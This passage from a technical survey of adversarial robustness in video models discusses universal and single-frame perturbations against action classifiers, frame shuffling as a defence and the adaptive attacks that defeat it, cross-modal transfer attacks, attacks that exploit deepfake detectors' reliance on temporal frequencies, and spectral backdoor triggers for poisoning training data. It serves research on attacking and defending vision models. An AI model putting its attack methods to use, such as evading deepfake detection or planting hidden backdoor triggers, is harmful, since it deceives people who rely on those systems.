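Static perturbations may be less effective where motion identifies the action. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) computed universal perturbations that made C3D, an early 3D network, misclassify one chosen class while leaving other classes mostly unaffected. No pixel value changed by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. On UCF-101, a dataset of human actions, a static pattern aimed at "apply lipstick" did about as well as one that varied over time. On a dataset of hand gestures, each pattern caused errors on about 85% of clips of a hand sliding right, but for a shaking hand the static pattern succeeded on 71% and the varying one on 79%. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to motion, since no other gesture in the dataset resembles shaking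 a hand. This is only one class, but it suggests that the Kinetics results may not hold for datasets where still frames reveal less about the action.

### Shuffling attacked videos

Shuffling the frames of an attacked video is a better test of timing, because each frame keeps the perturbation computed for it and only the order of the frames changes. A model that treated the clip as an unordered set of frames would make the same prediction before and after shuffling.

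For I3D and SlowFast, shuffling removed almost all of the attack's effect, and accuracy was close to that on shuffled clean videos. Accuracy for ir-CSN rose from 8.3% to more than 50% at every chunk size, while X3D recovered less. Shuffling within chunks of four frames was enough, although this moves a frame by at most three places. Shuffling also makes neighbouring frames less alike, in both the footage and the perturbation, yet it restored the correct labels. As with the shuffled flickering pattern, pixel differences between neighbouring frames were not enough to fool the models.

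Hwang and colleagues propose two reasons why an attack might fail after shuffling. The attack may depend on its temporal pattern, which is how the perturbation changes from frame to frame, or on temporal position, so that each frame's perturbation works only at the position the attacker computed it for.

To test whether the perturbation's position in the clip matters, they copied one frame of an attacked video, together with its perturbation, to every position. Accuracy rose to between 46% and 61%. Compared with clean videos frozen in the same way, the perturbation lowered accuracy by only 8 to 9 percentage points on I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, and by 21.5 points on X3D.

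Copying one frame's perturbation changes the temporal pattern as well as the position, so the experiment does not fully separate the two causes. But the lack of variation cannot be the whole explanation, because the static attack worked well when the researchers optimised one pattern for all positions together, whereas the copied perturbation was suited to only one. The researchers also ran I-FGSM on a frozen clean video. Its frames were identical, but the perturbations for the first, 12th and 31st frames looked quite different, so position must have caused the difference.

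Li and colleagues had earlier seen a similar effect in C3D, which takes 16 frames. They computed perturbations for overlapping clips, then compared the perturbations for the same frame of video. When the frame had a different position in each clip, the average correlation between its two perturbations was only 0.17 to 0.47. Some of this mismatch may have arisen because the clips did not contain exactly the same frames.

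The correlations between the perturbation at the fifth position and those at the next six were 0.40, 0.42, 0.34, 0.39, 0.31 and 0.35, so perturbations an even number of places apart tended to match better. This may be because C3D repeatedly merges neighbouring time steps in pairs.

### Perturbing a single frame

Attacking a single frame gives more direct evidence about position. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang and colleagues used I-FGSM to attack each of the 32 frames separately on I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN. I3D was much more vulnerable at every fourth frame from 3 to 31 than at the frames between them. SlowFast was most vulnerable at every fourth frame from 1 to 29. ir-CSN was more evenly vulnerable, though somewhat more so towards the ends of the clip.

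The structure of the networks explains these patterns. I3D's first layer combines five frames at a time and moves forward by two, and a later pooling step drops every other result, leaving one output for every four frames. The trained weights also give the last of the five frames the most influence, with average magnitudes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 from first to last. Together, these features make every fourth frame count far more than the others.

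In this version of SlowFast, the Fast pathway takes all 32 frames and the Slow pathway takes every fourth. The eight vulnerable frames are the ones that both pathways use. The early layers of ir-CSN do not skip frames, which is consistent with its vulnerability being spread more evenly across frames.

A single-frame perturbation with ε = 4/255, placed at the most vulnerable position, fooled I3D on 95% of videos, SlowFast on 90% and ir-CSN on 79%. The static attack changed every frame under the same limit but fooled them on 82%, 73% and 73%. The two studies used different samples of videos, so the comparison is rough. Still, having to use the same pattern at every position seems to lower an attack's success rate more than leaving 31 frames untouched.

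Unlike a static perturbation, a one-frame perturbation spreads its energy equally over all temporal frequencies. Moving it to another frame does not change this energy distribution or the size of the jumps when it appears and disappears, but it can determine whether the attack succeeds.

Hwang and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to each frame in turn, with changes of up to 64 on the 0 to 255 scale. I3D and SlowFast were vulnerable at the same regularly spaced frames, even though the noise was not fitted to any position. Moving a universal perturbation from frame to frame gave a similar result. The way each network samples its input can explain these differences, whereas the temporal spectrum and the pixel similarity of neighbouring perturbation frames cannot, because both stay the same when the perturbation moves.

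The same structure affects whether a perturbation made for one position works at another. In I3D and SlowFast, perturbations carry over best between the vulnerable frames. They also carry over fairly well to adjacent frames in I3D and ir-CSN, but not in SlowFast, because its Slow pathway skips those frames. *Temporal Shuffling* reports that perturbations for X3D carry over well between positions, which helps explain why X3D recovered less when the researchers shuffled attacked videos.

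Attackers can exploit the regular spacing even when they do not know where a clip begins. The researchers placed a universal perturbation in four of every 32 frames, so that at least one perturbed frame always fell at a vulnerable position. At perturbation limits of 32 to 64 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, this fooled I3D and SlowFast on more than 70% of videos.

### Shuffling as a defence

Hwang and colleagues used these findings to build a defence that requires no further training. For each position in a new clip, it picks a random nearby frame other than the one already there and copies a short run of frames starting from that point. Some frames may be repeated and others left out. The defence makes ten such clips, classifies them and combines the results.

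The researchers chose how far frames could move and how long the copied runs were separately for each model. SlowFast did best with moves of at most two places, which avoid its transferable positions four frames apart, while ir-CSN and X3D needed moves of up to 16. They tuned both settings against I-FGSM at 4/255, which they also used in the main evaluation, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. The table shows accuracy with the defence in place, with a limit of 8/255 for the one-frame attack.

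| Input | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean videos | 97.7% | 95.9% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| I-FGSM | 94.1% | 89.1% | 70.3% | 37.6% |
| I-FGSM averaged over random shuffles | 0.6% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 1.1% |
| One-frame attack | 97.7% | 95.4% | 86.5% | 48.3% |
| One-frame attack averaged over random shuffles | 96.9% | 85.8% | 82.0% | 16.9% |

Shuffling restored nearly all of I3D's accuracy against ordinary I-FGSM, with little loss on clean videos. Shuffling was much less effective on X3D, where denoising alone reached 74.4%. Static perturbations were also most successful on X3D. Both results suggest that attacks on X3D depend less on exact timing.

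An attacker who knows about the defence can search for a perturbation that works on average over its random choices. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies this method, called expectation over transformation, to randomised defences. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\tau(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\nabla_x f(\tau(x))\big].$$

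Here τ is a random transformation, in this case a shuffle, and f is the classifier's output. At each step, the attacker estimates the average from a sample of shuffles.

The defence gave almost no protection against I-FGSM combined with this method. Accuracy was 0.6% to 6.2%, about the same as for ordinary I-FGSM without a defence. This may be because an attack that averages over shuffles can use a static pattern, or anything else that still works when the frames are reordered. Shuffling has no effect on a pattern that is identical in every frame, and such patterns fool the undefended models on most videos. Testing the defence against static perturbations would check this explanation directly, but Hwang and colleagues did not include them in the comparison.

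An attacker can remove the dependence on position without lowering the success rate much. Li and colleagues found that a universal pattern for the lipstick class succeeded on 84% of clips when aligned with them, but on an average of 68% across all possible offsets. A second pattern, which they trained to work at every offset, averaged 84%.

The defence worked better against the one-frame attack. A shuffle may move the altered frame to a less vulnerable position or leave it out, and the attacker has altered no other frame. An attacker who averaged over shuffles still reduced accuracy on X3D from 48.3% to 16.9%. With the flickering attack, averaging reduced accuracy to between 55% and 61% across the four models, still above the undefended level. Shuffling may help against an attacker who can make only certain kinds of change, but it did not stop one who could alter every pixel within the budget.

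Shuffling also did poorly in later tests. In the 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, robust accuracy under I-FGSM at 8/255 was 5.3% with shuffling and 5.2% without a defence. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested shuffling at 4/255 on SlowFast and another 3D network, using 100 Kinetics-400 videos. Accuracy was 80% and 86% under ordinary PGD, but 2% to 6% under attacks that took the defence into account.

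Jiang and colleagues also tried an attack that combines gradients from temporally rearranged versions of a video but uses no knowledge of the defence. Accuracy with shuffling was 4% and 5%. An attacker can therefore defeat the shuffling without knowing it is in use, as long as the perturbation does not depend on exact timing.

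## Perturbations that make neighbouring frames dissimilar

Shuffling works best against perturbations that fit particular positions in a clip. An image classifier processes one frame at a time, so a perturbation computed on it cannot depend on a frame's position. In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim and colleagues used image classifiers to build a universal perturbation for video and added a term that gives neighbouring frames different features. Their results are the main evidence for the hypothesis that attacks on video succeed by disrupting the relation between frames.

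### Attacking video models through image models

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, had already shown that an attacker can fool video models without access to one. Their image-to-video attack perturbs each frame separately to lower the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed frames' features in a middle layer of an image classifier. With an ensemble of image classifiers and ε = 16/255, it fooled six video models on an average of 77.9% of Kinetics-400 videos and 65.7% of UCF-101 videos. These were 50-layer and 101-layer versions of SlowFast, TPN and the non-local network, which adds attention-like layers to I3D.

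Wei and colleagues explain the transfer by the similarity of features in image and video models. As the attack moved the image model's features away from their clean values, a video model's features moved away too, with a correlation close to 1. This correlation is weak evidence, because any two steadily falling curves correlate strongly. The comparison between image classifiers is more informative, since on Kinetics-400 the attack averaged 75% with ResNet-101 but only 54% to 58% with AlexNet, SqueezeNet or VGG-16. All six video models are built on 3D versions of ResNet, so the transfer probably depends partly on shared architecture.

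### The two loss terms

In ordinary footage, neighbouring frames have similar features. On UCF-101, a universal version of the image-to-video attack lowered the similarity between all pairs of frames, but Kim and colleagues wanted to reverse the pattern, so that the nearest frames would be the least alike.

Their perturbation normally has 32 frames, δ₁ to δ₃₂, and repeats to cover longer videos. For a photograph x and an image model's features F, the attack minimises the sum of two terms:

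$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(F(x+\eta_k),\,F(x+\delta_n)\big), \qquad L_{\text{temp}} = \sum_{j\in J}\cos\big(F(x+\delta_n),\,F(x+\delta_{n+j})\big).$$

The first term makes the perturbed photograph's features differ from those of the original. It pairs the original with K = 4 samples of random noise, η_k, to keep the perturbation from overfitting the training images. The second term makes features differ between copies of the same photograph that carry different frames of the perturbation, one or two places apart in either direction.

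None of these steps requires a video. The training images were 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and the "video" in the second term is one photograph repeated, so only the perturbation changes between frames. Training on UCF-101 frames instead gave almost the same average success rate on Kinetics-400 (79.2%, compared with 79.3%).

### How much the temporal term adds

At ε = 16/255, the perturbation computed on ResNet-101 fooled the six video models on an average of 79.3% of Kinetics-400 videos, compared with 65.9% for the universal image-to-video attack. On UCF-101, the averages were 52.0% and 30.5%. The rate was higher than the universal attack's for every model on both datasets.

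Kim and colleagues define the success rate without specifying whether it counts videos that the model misclassified before the attack. They probably excluded such videos, since a few of their success rates on UCF-101 are lower than the model's error rate on clean videos. For example, one perturbation scored 8.1% against a SlowFast network that misclassifies 9.8% of clean videos. The ranking of the two attacks would be the same either way.

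The temporal term does not account for the whole improvement, because the image-to-video attack also lacks the random noise, which Kim and colleagues describe as highly effective. Their ablation is a better test. One version of the attack used six noise samples and no temporal term, while the other used four and compared each frame with its two immediate neighbours. Both needed the same amount of computation, and the version with the temporal term did clearly better. However, four noise samples had already worked better than any other number, so adding two more was a poor use of computation. Using more photographs or more steps instead would have made a stronger control.

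Wang, Guo and Wang (2023), in *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos*, tested nearly the same temporal term in an attack that computes a separate perturbation for each video. They added the average similarity of adjacent perturbed frames to the loss of the image-to-video attack and changed nothing else. The table gives average success rates against the same six types of video model, without and with the term. The second figure in Kim and colleagues' column also includes the effect of the random noise.

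| Image model | Kim and colleagues, Kinetics-400 | Wang, Guo and Wang, Kinetics-400 | Wang, Guo and Wang, UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 65.9% → 79.3% | 75.8% → 77.6% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
| VGG-16 | 52.1% → 73.4% | 56.4% → 58.8% | 36.6% → 38.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 60.0% → 64.8% | 55.4% → 54.8% | 36.3% → 36.8% |
| AlexNet | Not tested | 57.8% → 58.8% | 39.4% → 43.1% |

Changing only the temporal term produced small gains and one slight loss. The UCF-101 test used only 101 videos, so the smallest gains come from very few of them. The term may do more for a universal perturbation, which cannot adapt to each video and so has more room to improve. Kim and colleagues also weighted their two terms equally, whereas Wang, Guo and Wang gave their temporal term a weight of 0.01. When Wang, Guo and Wang raised that weight to 0.1 with VGG-16, the attack did slightly worse than with no temporal term.

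The method assumes that frames with different features in an image model also have different features in a video model. Wang, Guo and Wang checked this on 400 clean Kinetics videos. The similarity of neighbouring frames in each of the four image models correlated with that in TPN-101 at 0.91 to 0.997. They suggest that the term failed with SqueezeNet because its frame similarities match those of the video models less well. But the correlation was even lower for AlexNet (0.91) than for SqueezeNet (0.93), and the term helped with AlexNet on both datasets.

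### The spectrum of a two-frame pattern

Kim and colleagues also repeated patterns of 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 32 frames over 32-frame UCF-101 clips, and found that two frames worked comparably well. A two-frame pattern has a very simple temporal spectrum. Let a and b be the values of one pixel in the two frames. The repeated sequence a, b, a, b, … is then

$$x(n) = m + (-1)^n d, \qquad m = \frac{a+b}{2}, \quad d = \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

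The first part is constant and the second reverses its sign at every frame. Over a clip with an even number of frames T, the DFT is therefore

$$X(0) = Tm, \qquad X(T/2) = Td, \qquad X(k) = 0 \ \text{ for all other } k.$$

The pattern contains only temporal frequency zero and the Nyquist frequency, apart from small components at other frequencies where clipping keeps a pixel within the valid range. The static part m and the alternating part d share the perturbation budget, because |m| + |d| equals the larger of |a| and |b|. If both frames perturb a pixel by the maximum amount, its perturbation is either purely static (a = b) or purely alternating (a = −b).

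The more alike the perturbation's two frames are in pixels, the less of its energy is at the Nyquist frequency. If the frames have equal energy and cosine similarity c, the share at that frequency is (1 − c)/2, so uncorrelated frames (c = 0) put half their energy there. Kim and colleagues measured the similarity of features rather than pixels or spectra, so the actual share is unknown, and any account of their attack in terms of frequency is an inference.

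It is also unclear whether the alternating part of the perturbation matters. The first loss term applies to each frame separately, so each frame of the perturbation is itself a universal image perturbation. The constant part may therefore account for much of the attack's effect, as static perturbations can fool video models on most videos. Repeating a single frame would have tested this, but the shortest pattern that Kim and colleagues tried had two frames. Another test would be to average each frame with the next. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) uses this check on perturbations that protect videos from generative models. On a two-frame pattern, averaging would remove the alternating part and leave the constant part, although it would also blur motion in the footage.

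Frame sampling also matters, because skipping frames can make an alternating pattern static, as in SlowFast's Slow pathway. Wei and colleagues' UCF-101 models take 32 consecutive frames, which preserves the alternation. Their Kinetics models take every other frame of 64, so a two-frame pattern added to all 64 frames would be static by the time it reached them.

The full 32-frame pattern probably has a different spectrum, because its loss also compares frames two places apart, and in an alternating pattern those frames are identical. A pixel version of the temporal term shows the effect. Summing the products of perturbation values one and two frames apart, in both directions, gives

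$$\sum_{j\in\{\pm1,\pm2\}}\sum_n x(n)\,x(n+j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k \big(2\cos\theta_k + 2\cos 2\theta_k\big)\,|X(k)|^2, \qquad \theta_k = \frac{2\pi k}{T}.$$

The weight is 4 for a static pattern and 0 for an alternating one, and its average over all frequencies is also 0. Its minimum, −2.25, occurs at about one cycle every three and a half frames. If features behaved like pixels, the 32-frame pattern would tend towards that frequency rather than alternation. Yet the two-frame pattern worked about as well, which suggests that success does not depend on one particular non-zero temporal frequency.

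Kim and colleagues also shifted the perturbation by one to eight frames relative to the video, and the attack's success rate stayed about the same. This is consistent with a perturbation that does not depend on its position in the video, but it does not show whether the order of the perturbation's frames matters, since shifting a repeating pattern preserves the order. Shuffling the 32 frames would be a better test. The original order places the least similar frames next to each other, so shuffling would make neighbouring frames more alike while keeping each frame's effect on the image features.

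### Averaging over shifts in time

An attacker with a video model can reduce the dependence on position directly. In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) first ranked the frames of 400 clips by their importance to each of six video models, for example by blanking each frame and measuring the change in loss. The rankings correlated only weakly between models, so a perturbation that concentrates on the frames most important to one model may miss those most important to another.

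Their attack shifts the clip by up to seven frames in either direction, treating it as a loop, and computes the gradient for each of the 15 versions. It then shifts the gradients back and averages them:

$$g = \sum_{i=-7}^{7} w_i\,S_{-i}\Big(\nabla J\big(S_i(x+\delta)\big)\Big).$$

Here S_i shifts the clip by i frames, J is the loss, and the weights w_i sum to 1 and are largest for small shifts. The attack averaged 61.6% success on Kinetics-400 and 48.6% on UCF-101 against models other than the one used to generate the perturbations.

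As a simplification, suppose each frame's gradient is the sum of one part that depends on the frame's content and another that depends only on the frame's position in the clip. Shifting the gradients back realigns the content parts, so averaging leaves them unchanged but blurs the position parts over 15 frames. With the weights that Wei and colleagues used, averaging would shrink a position effect that repeats every four frames, like the one in I3D and SlowFast, to less than 0.1% of its size. The perturbation can still change rapidly with the content. Wei and colleagues describe their perturbations as lacking temporal consistency and suggest that a defence could check for this.

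The benefit depends on the source model. When Kim and colleagues used temporal translation to make universal perturbations, average success on Kinetics-400 rose from 61.3% to 70.9% with SlowFast-101 as the source, but fell from 60.0% to 47.7% with TPN-101. Wei and colleagues had also found little gain with TPN-101 and concluded that it is less sensitive to temporal patterns.

### Keeping neighbouring frames consistent

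Li, Ni and Pang (2025), in *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition*, argue that making neighbouring frames dissimilar weakens an attack by sending it in a different direction at each frame. For their own attack, they remove the people and objects from another video and blend the remaining background into each frame at a strength of 20%. Ten steps of PGD then push the model's prediction towards the action class of that background, keeping each pixel within 16/255 of the original.

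The attack keeps its choice of background and the gradient of its loss consistent over time. When it chooses backgrounds for neighbouring frames, a reward favours those to which a classifier assigns similar class probabilities, measured by cosine similarity. An extra term makes the loss gradients for neighbouring frames point in similar directions. Neither measure compares the features of the attacked frames, which Kim and colleagues make dissimilar.

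Both kinds of consistency helped. Across the six video models, the full attack averaged 66.3% success on UCF-101. The average fell to 61.4% without the reward for consistent backgrounds and to 55.5% without the gradient term. But too much weight on the gradient term lowered success. With a non-local network as the source, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced success against SlowFast-101 from 71.3% to 48.5%.

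In pixels, this method pulls in the opposite direction from that of Kim and colleagues. If neighbouring frames X_t and X_{t+1} receive the same background B, the difference between the blended frames is

$$\big(0.8X_{t+1}+0.2B\big)-\big(0.8X_t+0.2B\big) = 0.8\,\big(X_{t+1}-X_t\big),$$

so blending makes them 20% more alike before PGD starts and the pixel limit applies. Consistent gradients have a similar effect. If every frame had the same gradient, each PGD step would add the same pattern to every frame, and the perturbation would be static. The method should therefore shift energy towards low temporal frequencies, but Li, Ni and Pang did not measure spectra.

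Li, Ni and Pang report that their attack transfers better than that of Wang, Guo and Wang, by 75.7% to 68.4% on Kinetics-400 and 66.3% to 51.5% on UCF-101. But the figures for Wang, Guo and Wang are averages over four image models, including weak sources such as AlexNet. With ResNet-101 alone, their complete attack, which also blends frames of the same video during the search, reached 79.6% and 68.8%. Li, Ni and Pang also chose backgrounds partly by how well they fooled a set of "target" models. If those included the models in the final test, their attack had information that a pure transfer attack lacks. The comparison therefore does not show that consistency works better than dissimilarity. Plinskiy and colleagues include the background-mixup attack in their benchmark but leave it out of their paper's breakdown by attack.

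The evidence for consistency is stronger on transformers. The background-mixup attack fooled four video transformers on 58% to 73% of Kinetics-400 videos, compared with 37% to 56% for an ensemble version of the image-to-video attack. However, Li, Ni and Pang did not test an attack that makes neighbouring frames dissimilar on those models.

The two approaches' results are compatible, since a video model can have more than one weakness, but their explanations conflict. The background-mixup attack should have transferred poorly if an attack had to make neighbouring frames dissimilar, but it did not. The temporal term usually raised success rates, which suggests that dissimilar frames do not generally weaken an attack. Making neighbouring frames dissimilar therefore seems to be one way to strengthen a transfer attack, but not a requirement. This assumes that the background-mixup attack does not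 also make the features of neighbouring frames dissimilar, which Li, Ni and Pang did not measure.

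## Dependence on narrow frequency bands in deepfake detectors and poisoned models

One way to test which temporal frequencies a model needs is to remove one frequency band from a video and measure how much worse the model performs. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* with deepfake detectors, which classify a video of a face as real or forged. The transfer attacks on action classifiers provide little evidence about which frequencies a model needs, because they shaped a perturbation's temporal spectrum only as a side effect.

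They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector scores each video for how likely it is to be fake, and AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector reaches 100%. AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the videos, so raising every score equally would not change it.

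### Why detectors learn temporal frequencies

Forgery software often leaves small inconsistencies between frames. In *Beyond Spatial Frequency*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) observed a fine fluctuation around the eyes in fake videos but not in real ones, and borders in the skin tone that appeared and vanished. Such flicker adds energy at certain temporal frequencies. Gu and colleagues argue that a network learns to detect this energy more easily than it learns to judge whether blinks and lip movements make sense, and that training then does little to make it learn anything else. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it separates real from fake videos in the training data but may fail on other data.

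Gu and colleagues suspected that detectors rely mainly on the amplitude of each Fourier coefficient, which is the strength of its wave, and much less on its phase. Kim and colleagues built a detector that uses amplitude explicitly. It subtracts a smoothed copy from each frame, which leaves the fine detail, and converts the result to greyscale. It then takes a Fourier transform over time at each pixel, across 32 frames, and keeps only the amplitudes. This produces 16 maps, one per temporal frequency. An image network processes the maps for the whole face and for five regions that a trained module selects. A 3D network processes the original clip in parallel.

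Kim and colleagues trained a network on the spectra alone to find out which part of the spectrum was useful. They trained it on fakes from three of the four forgery methods in FaceForensics++, a standard deepfake dataset, and tested it on fakes from the fourth. The average AUC was 92.3% with magnitudes, 55.3% with phases and 89.4% with both. Without the smoothing step, the AUC with magnitudes was only 62.3%, so the useful flicker is in fine spatial detail.

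The poor result for phase does not show that phase carries no information. If a clip starts s frames later, and one ignores what happens at its ends, each coefficient X(k) becomes

$$e^{2\pi i ks/N}\,X(k).$$

If the flicker starts at a different point, its magnitude stays the same but its phase changes. The network would therefore have to recognise the same flicker under many sets of phases, one for each possible starting point.

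### Suppressing one temporal band at a time

Gu and colleagues tested nine detectors, including the one by Kim and colleagues, on FaceForensics++. For a signal with amplitudes A(k) and phases P(k), they multiplied the amplitudes by a mask M(k) that suppresses the chosen band, and then transformed back:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M(k)\,A(k)\,e^{iP(k)}\big).$$

Suppression reduced AUC by up to 41.2% of its original value in the three recurrent detectors, which process frames in order and keep a running memory. The largest reduction was 36.8% among the three convolutional detectors and 30.6% among the three transformers. All nine detectors score at least 98% on unaltered videos from this dataset, so these losses correspond to AUCs of roughly 58%, 63% and 69%.

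Gu and colleagues mark the most damaging bands as shaded regions on a graph, without stating their frequencies or the loss in each. Their results show that some bands matter more than others, but do not make clear whether slow or fast changes matter most. Work by Kim and colleagues suggests that fast changes matter, because their detector did worse on heavily compressed videos. They found that compression preserves low temporal frequencies and weakens high ones.

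The band test does not isolate amplitude, because setting a wave's amplitude to zero also removes its phase. Gu and colleagues also ran the detectors on videos stripped of all amplitude information, and AUC fell by 25 to 30 percentage points. Some of that loss may be due to the detectors never having seen such videos in training.

Suppressing a band can also add a false cue. If a pixel changes abruptly in one frame, as in a blink, removing one frequency from its sequence leaves a faint wave running through the whole clip. A real face might then flicker like a forged one. AUC falls whether fakes start to look real or real videos start to look fake, so distinguishing the two effects requires separate scores for real and fake videos.

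Two later tests by Gu and colleagues suggest that false cues contribute to detectors' errors. One test weakened just one or two temporal frequencies. The other compressed videos heavily three times and converted them to 10 frames per second and back, which should destroy more of the temporal evidence because a video at 10 frames per second cannot carry changes faster than 5 cycles per second. Yet all nine detectors did slightly worse in the first test. An unfamiliar pattern in the input might explain this more easily than lost information does.

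The alterations were also very small, changing a typical pixel value by about half a step on the 0 to 255 scale when one or two frequencies were weakened, judging by the image-quality scores. Gu and colleagues applied these changes to the face crops that each detector had already prepared, not to the video files. Saving a video rounds its pixel values to whole numbers, which would erase many changes of that size. The test is therefore better evidence of the detectors' sensitivity than of the danger from a real attacker.

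The detectors' sensitivity might also come from missing frames in some training videos. The resulting jumps would alter the videos' temporal spectra, and a detector could learn the jumps instead of the forgery. When Gu and colleagues removed frames at random from 484 videos, the average energy rose by 2.4% at the lowest non-zero frequency and by 5.9% at the highest. Because the change was so broad, they thought it was unlikely to be the only cause of the sensitivity, but they could not rule out a contribution.

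### Training on altered spectra

SpInShield, the defence that Gu and colleagues propose, trains a detector on videos whose temporal spectra keep changing. It divides the face into an 8-by-8 grid and takes the temporal spectrum of the average brightness in each square. A small network, the generator, then chooses how much to strengthen or weaken each frequency there:

$$\hat{A}(k) = A(k)\,\exp\big(\alpha\tanh G(k)\big).$$

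G(k) is the generator's output, and α = 0.6 keeps each amplitude between 55% and 182% of its original value. The average brightness and the phases stay the same until the program clips pixel values to the valid range.

The generator learns to choose changes that cause errors, while the detector learns to classify both the original and the altered clip correctly. Training also applies two penalties to the detector. One pushes its outputs for the two versions to agree, which is what prediction consistency means here. The other shapes its internal features so that a second network cannot identify which version they came from. Only the detector is used after training.

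Gu and colleagues trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on six other sets of videos. The table gives average AUCs, with the best of the nine earlier detectors chosen separately for each test.

| Test | Best earlier detector | SpInShield |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered videos | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| One to three random bands suppressed | 69.1% | 89.4% |
| One or two frequencies weakened | 71.4% | 90.5% |
| Smooth tilt across the spectrum | 66.6% | 88.5% |
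| Random noise in the amplitudes | 63.5% | 87.4% |
| Upload to video platforms and download | 83.1% | 89.9% |
| Heavy compression at 10 frames per second | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Spectrum optimised against each detector | 59.5% | 66.0% |

The four tests that alter the spectrum by fixed rules resemble SpInShield's training, and its advantage is largest in them. The advantage is smaller under compression and platform processing, though those tests matter more in practice because they involve no attacker.

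About two-thirds of the improvement was achieved without the generator, which searches for damaging spectral changes. Averaged over the four fixed spectral tests, the same video transformer scored 57.8% with none of these methods, 78.4% with both penalties and random spectral changes of similar strength in place of the generator, and 88.9% with the complete method.

In the most demanding test, shown in the last row, the attacker knew the detector and optimised the amplitudes separately for each video, keeping each between 61% and 165% of its original value. These limits are narrower than those in training, yet SpInShield's AUC fell from 93.3% to 66.0%. Training on one damaging change per clip at each step evidently does not cover the worst changes within the same range. PGD, which alters pixels directly, reduced SpInShield's AUC to 79.2% at 2/255 and 65.0% at 4/255. The AUC of the most accurate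 earlier detector fell to 67.3% and 57.1%.

### Whether the useful cue is also the weakness

If temporal flicker makes detectors both accurate and fragile, the most accurate detectors should lose the most when the videos' spectra change. The figures from Gu and colleagues partly fit this prediction. The two earlier detectors with the highest AUCs on unaltered videos lost an average of 26 and 25 percentage points in the four fixed spectral tests, while the other seven lost 17 to 20. But detectors with higher AUCs also have more to lose, and all nine ended between 60% and 68%. The exception is SpInShield, which was the most accurate on unaltered videos but lost only about four points, so high accuracy does not require this much sensitivity to the spectrum.

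The detector by Kim and colleagues, which uses an explicit temporal spectrum, averaged 92.2% AUC on five unseen datasets, the highest in their comparison. It starts from the trained 3D network of an earlier detector, FTCN, which averages 90.6% on the same datasets, so adding the spectra and the new modules that process them improved AUC by 1.6 points. The part that processes temporal frequencies reached only about 60% by itself on each of three of those datasets, although it did well on unseen forgery methods within FaceForensics++.

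Both detectors were among the nine that Gu and colleagues tested. Under the fixed spectral changes, the average AUC of the detector by Kim and colleagues fell from 87.1% to 67.5%. FTCN, which never computes a temporal Fourier transform, fell almost as much, from 84.4% to 65.3%. A detector can therefore depend on temporal frequencies without computing the transform, and computing it seems to add little to that dependence.

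Under ordinary distortions, the detector by Kim and colleagues kept an AUC above 97% on blurred and resized videos, but averaged 88.0% under compression and 55.0% under added noise. They attribute both losses to damaged temporal information. Xception, a network that examines single frames, scored 62.1% under compression and 53.8% under noise, so detectors without a temporal cue can be at least as fragile. The temporal cue also causes errors, as when moving reflections on a person's glasses led the detector to label genuine footage as fake.

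Temporal order matters far more to these detectors than to action classifiers, which can often recognise an action from a still frame. Shuffling the frames reduced AUC on FaceForensics++ from 99.6% to 56.0% for Kim and colleagues' detector, and from 99.7% to 62.2% for AltFreezing, an earlier detector. A shuffled real video flickers as much as a shuffled fake, so frame shuffling would not work as a defence here.

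### A trigger spread across the spectrum

Deepfake detectors come to depend on certain frequencies by accident, but a backdoor attack creates such a dependence deliberately. The attacker adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to some training videos and labels them all with one target class. A model trained on this poisoned data behaves normally on clean videos but assigns videos with the trigger to the target class. Backdoors show what a model can be taught to respond to, whereas the adversarial perturbations in earlier sections exploit weaknesses that a model already has.

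Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, hid the trigger in a video's spectrum. They treated a video as a weighted sum of basis videos, each of which is a single wave in space and time. With the 3D DFT, the value at frame n₀, row n₁ and column n₂ is

$$v(n_0,n_1,n_2) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k_0,k_1,k_2} V(k_0,k_1,k_2)\,\exp\!\left[2\pi i\left(\frac{k_0n_0}{N_0}+\frac{k_1n_1}{N_1}+\frac{k_2n_2}{N_2}\right)\right],$$

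where N₀, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of frames, rows and columns, and N is their product. The DCT version uses cosines instead. The trigger adds the same number δ to a chosen set of K weights. Every basis wave extends over the entire clip, so the change reaches every pixel of every frame. By Parseval's identity, its average squared size per pixel value is

$$\frac{K\delta^2}{N^2}.$$

N is over a million for a short clip, so a large change to a few thousand weights is faint in each frame. Li and colleagues' reported image-quality scores imply a typical change of about 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

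A model can still learn such a faint pattern because the pattern is nearly the same in every poisoned video. If τ is the trigger, comparing a poisoned video with it gives

$$\langle v+\tau,\,\tau\rangle = \langle v,\tau\rangle + \lVert\tau\rVert^2.$$

The first term varies in size and sign with the content of the video. The second is always positive and adds up the small changes at all N positions. Repeated filters followed by averaging can accumulate weak evidence in a similar way, although no network computes exactly this sum.

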